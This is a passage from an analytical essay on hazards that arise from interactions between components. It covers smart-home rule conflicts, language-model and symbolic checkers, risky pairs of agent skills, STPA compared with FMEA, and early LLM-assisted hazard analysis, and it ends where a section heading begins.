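| Enabling condition | One rule makes another rule's condition true | One rule puts the house in holiday mode, which allows another to shut off the water at noon |
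| Disabling condition | One rule makes another rule's condition false | A rule turns off a floor lamp at bedtime, and a break-in detector that relies on the lamp stops working |

Chi and colleagues built the two television rules and ran them on the same window opener to see what a race does in practice. Sometimes the window only opened or only closed, and sometimes it did both, in either order. Covert triggering can be more dangerous. For example, a person who turns on the television while on the way home might also open a window, which could let in a burglar.

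The window hazard combines two of these kinds. The heating covertly triggers the damp controller, which opens the windows. The controller also makes the alarm's condition false, through the alarm's exception. Neither link looks dangerous on its own, since the controller is meant to open a window in a warm room.

Chi and colleagues also wrote a program, HomeGuard, that finds such interactions without a language model. It extracts the rules from the code of smart-home apps, turns them into logical formulas and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. If *T*, *C* and *A* stand for trigger, condition and action, a race between rules 1 and 2 requires three things:

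- *T*₁ = *T*₂, so that the same event starts both rules.
- *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ≠ ∅, so that both conditions can hold at once.
- *A*₁ = ¬*A*₂, so that the actions are opposites.

For the two television rules, a rainy day at 31 °C meets all three requirements, so the solver finds a race. If the second rule closed the window only below 10 °C, no temperature would satisfy both conditions and the solver would find no race.

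The solver can only use links that someone has put into the formulas. Lin, Li and colleagues, in *CP-IoT*, therefore classify interactions through the physical environment separately from interactions through software. In one of their examples, movement in a room turns on a fan, the fan lowers the temperature, and the cold makes another rule turn on the heater. The rules alone don't determine whether this happens, because it depends on the kind of fan. A fan that draws in cold air from outside could set off the heater, but a ceiling fan hardly changes the temperature of a room.

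### Language models against a symbolic checker

A language model might supply such physical links from general knowledge, but it also has to trace them from rule to rule. In *Cracking IoT Security*, Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues (2026) tested this on rules for openHAB, a smart-home platform. They compared five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama) with a symbolic checker, which analyses the rules by formal logic, as HomeGuard does. They gave each model zero, one or two worked examples.

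The models showed some understanding of what the rules meant, particularly where one rule interfered with the action or condition of another. Their accuracy fell considerably when they had to follow the structure of several rules together, most clearly on a second set of rules, which the researchers had rewritten from the originals to make the structure harder to follow. No model was reliable across all kinds of interaction. The checker's results stayed stable on both sets.

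A symbolic checker has an advantage here because once it has translated a rule into a formula, how the rule was written no longer matters. The models did worse on the rewritten rules, which suggests they had partly relied on familiar forms. The answer key may also have helped the checker. It came from oHIT, an earlier project on openHAB rules, whose results people had validated by hand. If the key lists mainly dangers that formal logic can express, a model would get no credit for identifying others.

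All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the study is poor evidence of how well a current model would trace a chain of rules. It gives better support for testing any model on rewritten rules as well as familiar ones, since a good score on the familiar rules can hide this weakness.

*SmartBench* (2026) gave 13 models descriptions of devices in homes and asked them to detect anomalies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66.1 per cent of the time on anomalies that did not depend on context. Spotting a fault that already exists seems easier than foreseeing one from a set of rules.

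### Adding the facts that the rules leave out

Sometimes the rules themselves don't contain enough information for a reader to find the hazard. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a home with two sensible rules. One switches off a smart plug in the living room at night to save energy. The other turns on a security camera when everyone has left. If the camera gets its power from that plug, the home loses its surveillance, but a reader couldn't learn from either rule that the camera depends on the plug.

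In another of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner passes the motion sensor in the entrance hall on its daily round. One rule treats movement there as a sign that somebody is home, and another unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is home, so the vacuum cleaner unlocks an empty apartment. A reader could guess from general knowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner might set off a motion sensor, but would need the floor plan to know whether it passes this one.

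Marghalani and colleagues put such facts into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The graph records which room each device is in, what it can do, and which readings or other devices it affects. For the vacuum cleaner, it links the machine's movement to the motion sensor's signal. A language model then receives the part of the graph for one apartment and looks for conflicts between the apartment's rules.

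They tested this on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. The rules came from public collections, with some adaptation. Of the 203 rules, 88 took part in a conflict:

- 38 in direct contradictions, where two rules give one device opposite commands
- 31 in conflicts through the environment, such as a heater that warms a room until a window opens
- 19 in longer chains through devices, sensors or wiring, such as the vacuum cleaner and the front door.

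The main comparison used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the graph. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Examples in the prompt | Rules alone | Rules and graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Three conflicts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Three conflicts and four harmless pairs | 0.66 | 0.95 |

When the model was given no examples, adding the graph raised recall from 48 to 80 per cent and hardly changed precision. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding conflicts that the model had previously missed, as one would expect if those conflicts depended on system-level facts.

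Besides the floor plan, the graph records general physical knowledge, such as the fact that heaters warm rooms. The experiment added both kinds of information at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. Whoever enters the link between a vacuum cleaner and a motion sensor has also already done the hardest part of finding that hazard. According to Marghalani and colleagues, the program that builds the graph gets these effects from device documentation and the text of the rules, but device documentation can't include which plug a particular family uses for its camera.

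The score of 0.95 is probably too optimistic, because the four harmless examples targeted the kinds of false alarm that the system had raised earlier on the same apartments. False alarms then fell from 20 to none. Marghalani and colleagues accept that the perfect precision is unlikely to hold in real homes.

### What the models found from the rules alone

Marghalani and colleagues say that no analysis of the text can detect conflicts that run through the environment or through chains of devices. This seems right for conventional checkers. The team rebuilt two such checkers from published descriptions, and the better one found 38 of the 88 conflicted rules, essentially all the direct contradictions and none of the other 50.

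The paper's own figures suggest that language models can detect some of the supposedly invisible conflicts from the text of the rules alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only that text, correctly flagged 56 of the 88 rules. Since only 38 rules took part in direct contradictions, at least 18 of the 56 must have been involved in the supposedly invisible conflicts. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly flagged 62 rules, including at least 24 involved in those conflicts.

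Some of these hits were probably luck. Claude also flagged 22 of the 115 harmless rules, or 19 per cent, and at that rate it would have flagged about ten of the 50 by chance. The score also gave credit for marking the right rule, whatever the model's reason. But 24 hits is well above ten, and the most likely explanation is that the model sometimes worked out from general knowledge that one device would affect another. If so, this is direct evidence that a language model can find interaction hazards that no component document mentions, though it missed many others.

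Hazards like the one in the house with the open windows remained difficult to detect even with the graph. Without examples in the prompt, the system found 34 of 38 direct contradictions but only 16 of 31 conflicts that arise through the environment. To find the environmental conflicts, it had to follow the link from a device to the temperature and on to another rule, then judge whether anyone would mind the result.

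That judgement can be hard for people too. Marghalani and colleagues list a grow-light that comes on below 200 lux and goes off above 800 as a harmless pair of rules. Chi and colleagues warn of a loop in a pair with the same form, where lights come on below 30 lux and go off above 50. Such rules loop only if the lamp is bright enough to raise the sensor's reading from below the lower limit to above the upper one. A lamp that adds 100 lux would flicker under the second pair of rules but not under the first. A reader needs to know the lamp's brightness and the sensor's position to tell a harmless pair from a loop.

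### Pairs of agent skills

The apartments in that test averaged about three rules each, so the model had few combinations to consider. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a much larger scale. Its program, SkillReact, checks pairs of agent skills from ClawHub, the marketplace whose skills KnotScryer also examined.

SkillReact sorts what a skill can do into eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data to the network, receiving data from it, reading settings from the computer's environment, starting other programs, using credentials such as passwords, and collecting information about the system. It then checks sets of skills for ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. For example, a set that can read files and send data to the network matches the pattern for leaking data.

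Of 1,520 skills, 869 matched a pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact merged the capabilities of the skills in each pair and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25 per cent. The flagged pairs have the structure in Spera's theorem, in which two safe sets of capabilities become unsafe when combined.

A flag of this kind is weak evidence of a hazard by itself. 57 per cent of skills failed on their own, which suggests that many useful programs can both read files and use the network. SkillReact also detects capabilities by searching for typical phrases and pieces of code, so it can take a sentence like "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill uses credentials. When Wang and colleagues had a language model label 50 skills independently, its labels agreed with SkillReact's only slightly more than expected by chance (an average kappa of 0.17). Agreement was moderate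 for sending data to the network but almost absent for reading files.

They therefore checked a sample by hand. The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches, because one pair can match several patterns. The researchers drew 20 matches for each of the ten patterns, 200 in all. They counted a match as a real risk if both skills actually had the capabilities in question and the harm could plausibly arise in some workflow.

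The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2 per cent of all matches, or about 14,400, are real risks (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 27.4). The share of *pairs* that are risky must be lower than the 22.25 per cent that SkillReact flagged. They estimate it at about 4 per cent of all pairs, assuming that a pair's different matches tend to be right or wrong together.

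The interval is wide because data leaks make up 43 per cent of the matches, but the sample contained only 20 of them, of which the auditor accepted two. If the auditor had accepted four, the overall estimate would have risen from 18 to more than 22 per cent. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any mistakes by the auditor.

In separate trials, whether an agent carried out a harmful request seemed to depend more on the model and the request than on which pair of skills was installed. The 18.2 per cent figure therefore estimates how often the means for a certain kind of harm are present, and is only weak evidence of how often harm would follow.

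### How well two models judged the pairs

Before the auditor decided, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each of the 200 matches. Each model read the documents of both skills, the passages that had led SkillReact to flag them, and the definition of the forbidden pattern. The models agreed on 159 matches, judging 16 real and 143 not real, and the auditor upheld all of these verdicts. Of the other 41, the auditor found 23 real and 18 not real.

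The figures for the disagreements show that the two models erred in opposite directions:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model called real | 21 | 52 |
| Of these, upheld by the auditor | 19 | 36 |
| Precision | 90 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Recall (out of 39 real risks) | 49 per cent | 92 per cent |

Claude missed half of the risks that the auditor accepted, while almost a third of GPT-5.5's warnings were false alarms. Using only one of them would have given a very different picture of the marketplace. Using both and sending the auditor only the cases where they disagreed would have reduced the auditor's work from 200 cases to 41 without changing any verdict.

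But that last result may overstate the models' accuracy, because the only auditor saw both models' answers before deciding. A person may be inclined to accept a verdict that two models have already reached and given reasons for, particularly after reviewing many cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a second auditor and a round in which the auditor decides before seeing the models' answers. Until someone does this, the 159 out of 159 could reflect accurate models, a deferential auditor, or both.

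### Recognising a named risk and searching for an unnamed one

Even if every verdict was correct, the models had an easier task than the householder, who has the harder job of thinking of the question. Each question put to the models specified two skills, the suspicious passages in each, and the kind of harm to consider. The household equivalent would be, "Could the heating and the damp controller together leave a window open while nobody is home?" Most adults who had read both manuals could answer that.

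A model that recognises a risk when someone names it can also search for risks, given a list of possible questions. For the skills, the list would combine every pair with every pattern, making 211,575 × 10 = 2,115,750 questions. A computer could get through them, but false alarms would be a serious problem. In the audited sample, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 16 of the 161 false matches, about 10 per cent. At that rate, it would raise about 209,000 false alarms over the whole list alongside some 13,000 real risks. Only 6 per cent of its warnings would be correct, so a model that performs well on a shortlist can be of little use without one. This estimate is pessimistic because most of the additional pairs do not even appear to have the relevant capabilities and would be easier to dismiss.

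The list also has to cover the right kind of harm. All ten patterns in SkillReact concern familiar attacks on computers, such as stealing passwords or installing a hidden program. A pair of skills that gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug would match none of them unless it happened to involve the same capabilities. Each pattern also forbids a combination of just two capabilities, so SkillReact flags a larger set of skills only if it would also flag some pair in it. Such a list cannot include a danger like the open windows, which requires three devices.

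The apartment test was closer to a real search, because the model received all the rules of an apartment and had to find the conflicting ones itself. But the task was explicitly to find conflicts between rules, and three rules make only three pairs to compare. A stricter test would give a model many documents, ask only what could go wrong, and include systems where nothing does. If the model named a specific hazard and explained how it arises, that would show it had found the hazard rather than confirmed somebody else's suspicion.

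### Dividing the work between model and checker

Quantrill and colleagues compared language models with a symbolic checker and found the checker more dependable. SkillReact uses the two approaches in sequence. A simple program applies fixed rules to all 211,575 pairs, a task for which language models are too slow and variable, and the models then help discard the four-fifths of the program's matches that are meaningless. Quantrill and colleagues recommend a similar combination, in which symbolic analysis finds the candidates and a model interprets the meaning of the rules to reduce false alarms.

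The models receive only the pairs that the program flags, so they cannot catch risks it misses. For example, the program could miss a skill whose author described its network access in unusual words. Wang and colleagues designed SkillReact to flag too much rather than too little, but they drew their sample only from flagged pairs. Nobody audited the other 164,500 pairs, so the number of real risks among them is unknown.

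Marghalani and colleagues tried this division of labour first, then reversed it. In an early version of their system, fixed database queries searched for conflicting rules. The queries ran reliably but found only direct contradictions. In the final version, the database only supplies the facts about an apartment, and the language model searches for conflicts. This made it possible to find the interaction between the vacuum cleaner and the camera, but it also introduced the errors that models make when they trace long chains.

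One fixed query remains at the end of their process. After the owner approves a repair, the query checks whether the two rules still give contradictory commands to the same device. This is a sensible test for a direct contradiction. But the rules for the vacuum cleaner and the front door never gave contradictory commands, so the query would apparently report that conflict as resolved whether or not the repair had worked.

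None of these studies tested in isolation the combination of a language model that proposes the links and a program that computes the closure. In a smart home, the model would propose physical links such as "the heating warms the room" or "the vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor", and a person could check each one against the actual house before relying on it. As with the AWS race, someone would also have to specify which outcomes count as bad, since a window opening in a warm room is recognizable as a hazard only if burglary is considered.

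## Hazard analysis that starts from the whole system

An owner who has burglars in mind will see a danger in the damp controller's manual that an owner worried only about mould will miss. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson developed, therefore begins with the outcomes that people want to avoid and turns to the components later. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

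1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some context.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each hazard could come about.

### Losses and hazards

A loss can be anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, from an injury to a damaged reputation. The family might name two losses, theft (L-1) and damage to the house from damp (L-2). Two hazards lead to them:

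- **H-1:** An intruder could get into the house while nobody is home (L-1).
- **H-2:** Moist air stays in the house for days (L-2).

The burglar is not part of the first hazard, because the family can control whether the house is open but not whether a burglar comes by. Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming components at this stage. An analyst who writes "the alarm fails" has already settled on one cause and may overlook others.

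The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H-1, the house must be closed to intruders whenever nobody is home. A further constraint is that if the house is open while nobody is home, someone must find out in time to close it. Neither constraint depends on which devices the family owns.

### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing commands, and a process model, which is its beliefs about whatever it controls. A machine's beliefs are the values it stores or infers, such as "the aircraft is on the ground".

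The controllers in the house are the family and the three devices:

| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Set the heating schedule, arm the alarm, close windows | What they see at home, warnings from the alarm |
| Heating | Warm the room | Time of day, room temperature |
| Damp controller | Open and close the windows | Room temperature, season |
| Alarm | Send a warning | Whether a window is open, whether the damp controller opened it, whether anyone is home |

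The damp controller receives no information about whether anyone is home. The alarm has this information but does not pass it on. According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. An analyst who misses the gap here can still find it in the next step.

### Unsafe control actions

Opening a window is not unsafe in itself, or nobody would have built a device to do it. The analyst has to say in which context it is unsafe, and goes through four types of unsafe control action to find out. For the damp controller's command to open the windows, the results might be:

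| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not open the windows when the air has been moist for days | H-2 |
| Given | The controller opens the windows when nobody is home | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The controller opens the windows after the family has checked them and is about to leave | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps the windows open after the family has left | H-1 |

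The analyst has found that the controller must not open the windows when nobody is home, and did so without considering the heating. Opening them is unsafe in an empty house whether the warmth comes from a radiator, the sun or an open door to the next room. A warning about a shared room would not cover the last case.

The alarm also has an unsafe control action, because it gives no warning when the damp controller has opened a window and nobody is home. Its manual presents this as a useful exception. Leveson and Thomas forbid analysts from crossing out the damp controller's unsafe command on the grounds that the alarm would notice an open window, because a safeguard may fail in the worst case, as the alarm does in this house.

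### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst works out why a controller would give an unsafe command. The controller may have broken down, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback was false, late or misinterpreted, or because the designers never provided it.

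One scenario for the house begins when the heating warms the room past 23 °C while the family is out. The damp controller treats the warmth as a sign of moist air and opens the windows. It receives no signal that the house is empty. The alarm detects the open windows but does not sound, because its designers assumed that any window the controller opened was harmless.

The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the command is correct but has no effect. For example, the controller might order the windows to close as the family leaves, but a window might jam. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing individual causes such as "sensor failure", since such a list does not show how several causes act together.

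The scenario suggests an inexpensive repair, which is to send the damp controller the alarm's information about who is home. The alarm's exception would then do much less harm. The loss of Mars Polar Lander, as described in Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), has the same form. The computer switched off the engines in the air because it had incorrectly registered that the spacecraft was on the ground.

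### Where the new information comes from

The three manuals supplied most of the entries in the table of controllers, but the analyst had to add other information. Only the alarm's manual covers burglary, and the analyst applied that loss to every device in the house. The analyst also identified the connections between the devices and the missing connection between the alarm and the damp controller. One manual gives the temperature at which the windows open, but the analyst had to work out what the controller's logic assumes at that temperature.

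Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident in which such a belief was wrong. An aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, unless it detected that the plane was on the ground, and one of the signs it used was wheel speed. On a very wet runway the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning, so the pilots could not use the reversers and the plane ran off the end of the runway. An accurate software manual would have described the signs, but the analyst would still have had to ask when a plane could be on the ground without them.

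According to the identifiability argument, nobody can tell two houses apart from identical manuals. STPA avoids this problem, without refuting the argument, by having someone collect the system-level facts that the manuals leave out. It may still miss some. The control structure shows commands and information, but Leveson and Thomas say that it usually does not show how close components are to each other, so the shared room could easily be missing from the diagram. The analyst would then find the heating scenario only by asking what else could warm the room, or by walking through the house.

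Some of the method's benefit comes from its questions, though, which can be asked without a visit. A reader with only the manuals, or a language model carrying out STPA, could list each device's commands and inputs and ask when each command would be dangerous. If they considered burglary, they could discover that the damp controller can open the windows of an empty house. A synthesis could include this warning, which applies to every house with these devices.

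### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older and more widely used method, works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. They then rank the failures so they can deal with the worst first.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. One possible failure is that the driver cannot switch from automatic to manual braking. The analyst scored this failure 5 out of 5 for severity, because the car might crash, 4 for probability, and 4 for the difficulty of detecting the fault beforehand. The risk score is the product of the three, 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, out of a possible 125.

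In the house, an engineer using FMEA would consider a heating system that never switches off, a jammed window motor and an alarm with a flat battery. The engineer would not list heating that reaches 24 °C on schedule, because it has not failed. The engineer might still discover the open windows by considering a fault in the damp controller's temperature sensor. If the sensor read too high, the windows could open while the family was out, and the alarm would ignore them. But the obvious remedy is a better sensor, and the windows would open at five o'clock even with a perfect one.

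### What each method found

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Two independent comparisons were less favourable to STPA.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students each analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, so that every method was applied once to every system. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

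| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44.3 per cent | 32.6 per cent | 23.1 per cent |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA but took longer, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. The figures in the first row of the table add up to exactly 100 per cent, which would be surprising if the methods had often found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once. The researchers probably counted duplicates separately, in which case the figures compare the lengths of the lists and do not show what each method missed. The experiment also produced only nine lists, from students with little experience of safety analysis.

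Sulaman and colleagues looked at what each method missed. One researcher had already applied STPA to the car's braking system, and another then applied FMEA without looking at the earlier results. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers matched the two lists and sorted the hazards by type, including a type for interactions between components:

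| | Hazards | Of these, component interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 11 on the STPA list, matching 13 on the FMEA list | 3 |
| Found only by STPA | 11 | 2 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 | 0 |

The numbers in the first row differ because two STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. Elsewhere, the paper says that nine hazards were found only by STPA, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matched FMEA hazards from STPA's total of 22.

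STPA therefore found all five of the interaction hazards that either method found, and FMEA found three. This supports the view that STPA is better at finding interaction hazards, but five is a very small number, and FMEA still found most of them. The researchers also used "component interaction" more loosely than Leveson defines an interaction accident, so some of the five may involve a failed component.

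The eight hazards that only FMEA found contradict the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. They included the failure to switch to manual braking, which had one of the highest risk scores in the analysis, and an attacker impersonating a measuring device. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results, although STPA described the causes in more detail, particularly delayed or missing signals.

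They also point out that the people who carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA had invented STPA or helped to develop it. In one of these comparisons, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official safety documents. This result is useful whoever obtained it, because the missing requirements can be judged on their merits. But people may work harder with a method they helped to develop, so such studies are weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer would find. For a dangerous system, it is probably safest to use both methods.

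### The analyst, the missing cases and the time

An STPA can only be as good as its control structure, and two analysts may draw different ones. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) admitted that people had so far applied STPA without rigorous procedures. In the comparison on the car's brakes, each method had only one analyst, so some of the differences may come from the two people rather than the methods.

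Thomas's remedy was a more systematic procedure that software can partly carry out. It breaks each context into variables and lists the combinations of their values in a table. For the command to open the windows, the variables might be whether the room is above 23 °C and whether anyone is home. That gives four combinations, and the command is hazardous in the two where nobody is home. The table makes it harder to skip a case, but someone still has to choose the variables. If an analyst left out whether anyone was home, the table would cover every combination of the chosen variables and still miss the risk of burglary.

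Leveson and Thomas also reply that later steps make up for many mistakes in the diagram. For instance, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will not examine it in the third step, but should find the same scenario in the fourth, when considering what happens if feedback is missing or late. This does not help if an arrow was left out of the diagram entirely.

An analyst also cannot show that the finished list of hazards is complete, because there is no limit to the number of contexts in which a command might be given. Ten yes-or-no facts about a house allow 1,024 combinations. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, which is plausible as a claim about commands alone, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration.

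The list of losses may also have gaps. Open windows could cause the water pipes to burst on a freezing afternoon, and an analysis that began with theft and damp might miss this. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to revise the list of hazards if they find an unsafe command that fits none of them, but an analyst must first recognize that the command is unsafe.

Another complaint is that the work is slow. In seminar slides on STPA, Kim cites an analysis of the US missile defence system by Pereira and colleagues (2006). After engineers had applied the standard methods, two people spent three months on STPA and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months while others fixed them. Six person-months is little for a missile defence system, and most of the delay came from repairing flaws that already existed.

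Leveson and Thomas recommend starting hazard analysis before the design exists, when changes cost least. They cite an estimate by Frola and Miller (1984) that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. A house full of devices from different manufacturers has no such stage, because nobody designs the whole. The family can usually analyse the system only after buying the parts.

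STPA asks four questions about each command, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of commands. In a house with 30 devices and two commands per device, that makes 240 questions, while checking every group of three devices would take 4,060 comparisons. Each question takes more thought than a comparison of two manuals, but a person could answer all 240 in a few days.

### Perrow and Leveson on foresight

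The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any analysis could make some systems safe. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise and criticise the theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

Perrow's theory depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its components can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that people should not build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

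He also argued that attempts to make these systems safer tend to backfire, because they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson agree with Perrow that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, and that backup parts can create new dangers. But they object that he considered backups the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

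Such measures can prevent a whole class of accidents without anyone predicting the individual scenarios. Measures that limit the harm don't require a full list of causes either. A shipbuilder provides lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. In the house, the family could fit restrictors that stop the windows from opening wide enough for a person to climb through. These would keep burglars out whether the heating, the sun or a faulty sensor caused them to open.

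The two sides therefore disagree less about how much people can foresee than about how much they must foresee to be safe. Leveson's side seems to have the stronger argument where people can name the dangerous state and block it at a reasonable cost. The family don't need to foresee the heating, but they must have thought of burglary. Perrow's point about the Fermi reactor also applies here. The family must check what else the restrictors do, because if they keep a burglar out, they also stop someone escaping a fire through the window.

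An analyst who knows the class of accident may not know how bad it could be. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars would not start after a ferry crossing in Washington state. A rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, and the ferries' movement triggered it. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Any ferry operator can plan for a car that fails to start without guessing the reason. But a plan for one stranded car would not have been enough, and to expect many at once, someone would have had to think of a cause they shared.

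In some systems, nobody can block the dangerous state without giving up the system's purpose. Foam broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launches for two decades. NASA knew about the problem but never fully understood it and failed to stop it. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers cannot decide alone how much risk is worth taking in such a case, because the decision is also moral and political. Perrow's advice not to build the system is still one possible answer.

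### Controllers without written rules

STPA assumes that an analyst can find out how each controller chooses its commands, which is difficult if the controller learned its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The result is a large set of numbers that no one can read as rules, so a component document can describe the training but not everything the program will do.

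Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method to such programs. They keep the first step but replace the control structure with the phases of the mission. They then look for unsafe actions in each phase by experiment, changing conditions such as wind or sensor noise. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that must fly through a forest and stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and tested how well it flew around a single tree, with 20 flights in the calm-air test:

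| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent |
| 2.25 m/s | 100 per cent |
| 4.5 m/s | 95 per cent |
| 9 m/s | 55 per cent |
| 18 m/s | 40 per cent |

If the drone had been tested only in calm air, it would have had a perfect success rate, even though it sometimes came closer to the tree than the limit allowed. In those cases it entered the hazardous state without suffering a loss. The first step of STPA distinguishes hazardous states from losses, which a success rate does not show.

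Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This looks too generous, since in their own results the drone broke the distance limit with no wind and failed one flight in 20 at 4.5 m/s. They added windy conditions to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work.

They accept that the method relies on experts to divide up the mission and is not guaranteed to find every dangerous scenario. The experiments can show how a learned controller behaves in particular conditions, but an analyst has to think of those conditions first, as someone did with the wind. Similarly, the damp controller's manual would not lead a reader to consider an empty house.

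## Language models asked to do hazard analysis

An analyst who uses STPA asks the same four questions about every command and then looks for the causes of every unsafe one. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a system with only five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to give some of this work to language models. How much their results reveal about interaction hazards depends largely on what they gave the models to read.

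### Component documents and system descriptions

Someone who wants a model to look for hazards in the house with the open windows could give it the three manuals. They could instead write a short description that puts the heating and the damp controller in the same room and includes the two temperatures and the alarm's exception.

The description makes the task much easier because its writer has already visited the house, picked the relevant facts out of three manuals and a floor plan, and put them side by side. Any description of a whole system supplies system-level facts in this way, so a model that finds the hazard from one has shown that it can analyse a system, but not that it can put the system together from separate documents.

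Many hazards in an ordinary system involve something breaking, so a model could score well by finding nine hazards out of ten and still miss every interaction hazard. Sulaman and colleagues avoided this problem by counting interactions between components separately.

### A water heater described arrow by arrow

In an early experiment, Diemert and Weber used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to help with an STPA of a water heater (*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023). The simplest heater had a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer. More complex heaters also had valves and a second feedback loop, such as a heat exchanger.

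The researchers drew the control structure themselves and turned every arrow in it into a sentence, so ChatGPT received a complete description of the connections. They also told it what counted as dangerous, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C. Then they asked it 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could lead to that temperature.

Diemert and Weber judged the answers word by word. They marked each word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect:

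| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Useful words | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 49 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 44 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 28 per cent | 36 per cent |

Counting words is a crude measure because a long wrong explanation counts more than a short one. But the decline is steep, and even the most complex version of the machine was very simple.

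In one of the errors, ChatGPT described a component correctly but missed its interaction with another. It wrote that the inflow valve controls how fast water enters the tank and does not affect the temperature of the water leaving it. But the incoming water may be as cold as 5 °C, so the valve and the heater jointly affect that temperature.

Diemert and Weber did not score such errors separately. Each of their questions specified a command, a way it could go wrong and a hazard, so the model never had to generate the question. They found that reading ChatGPT's explanations, including wrong ones, gave them ideas of their own, and the word counts do not include these ideas.

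### Analyses from a name alone

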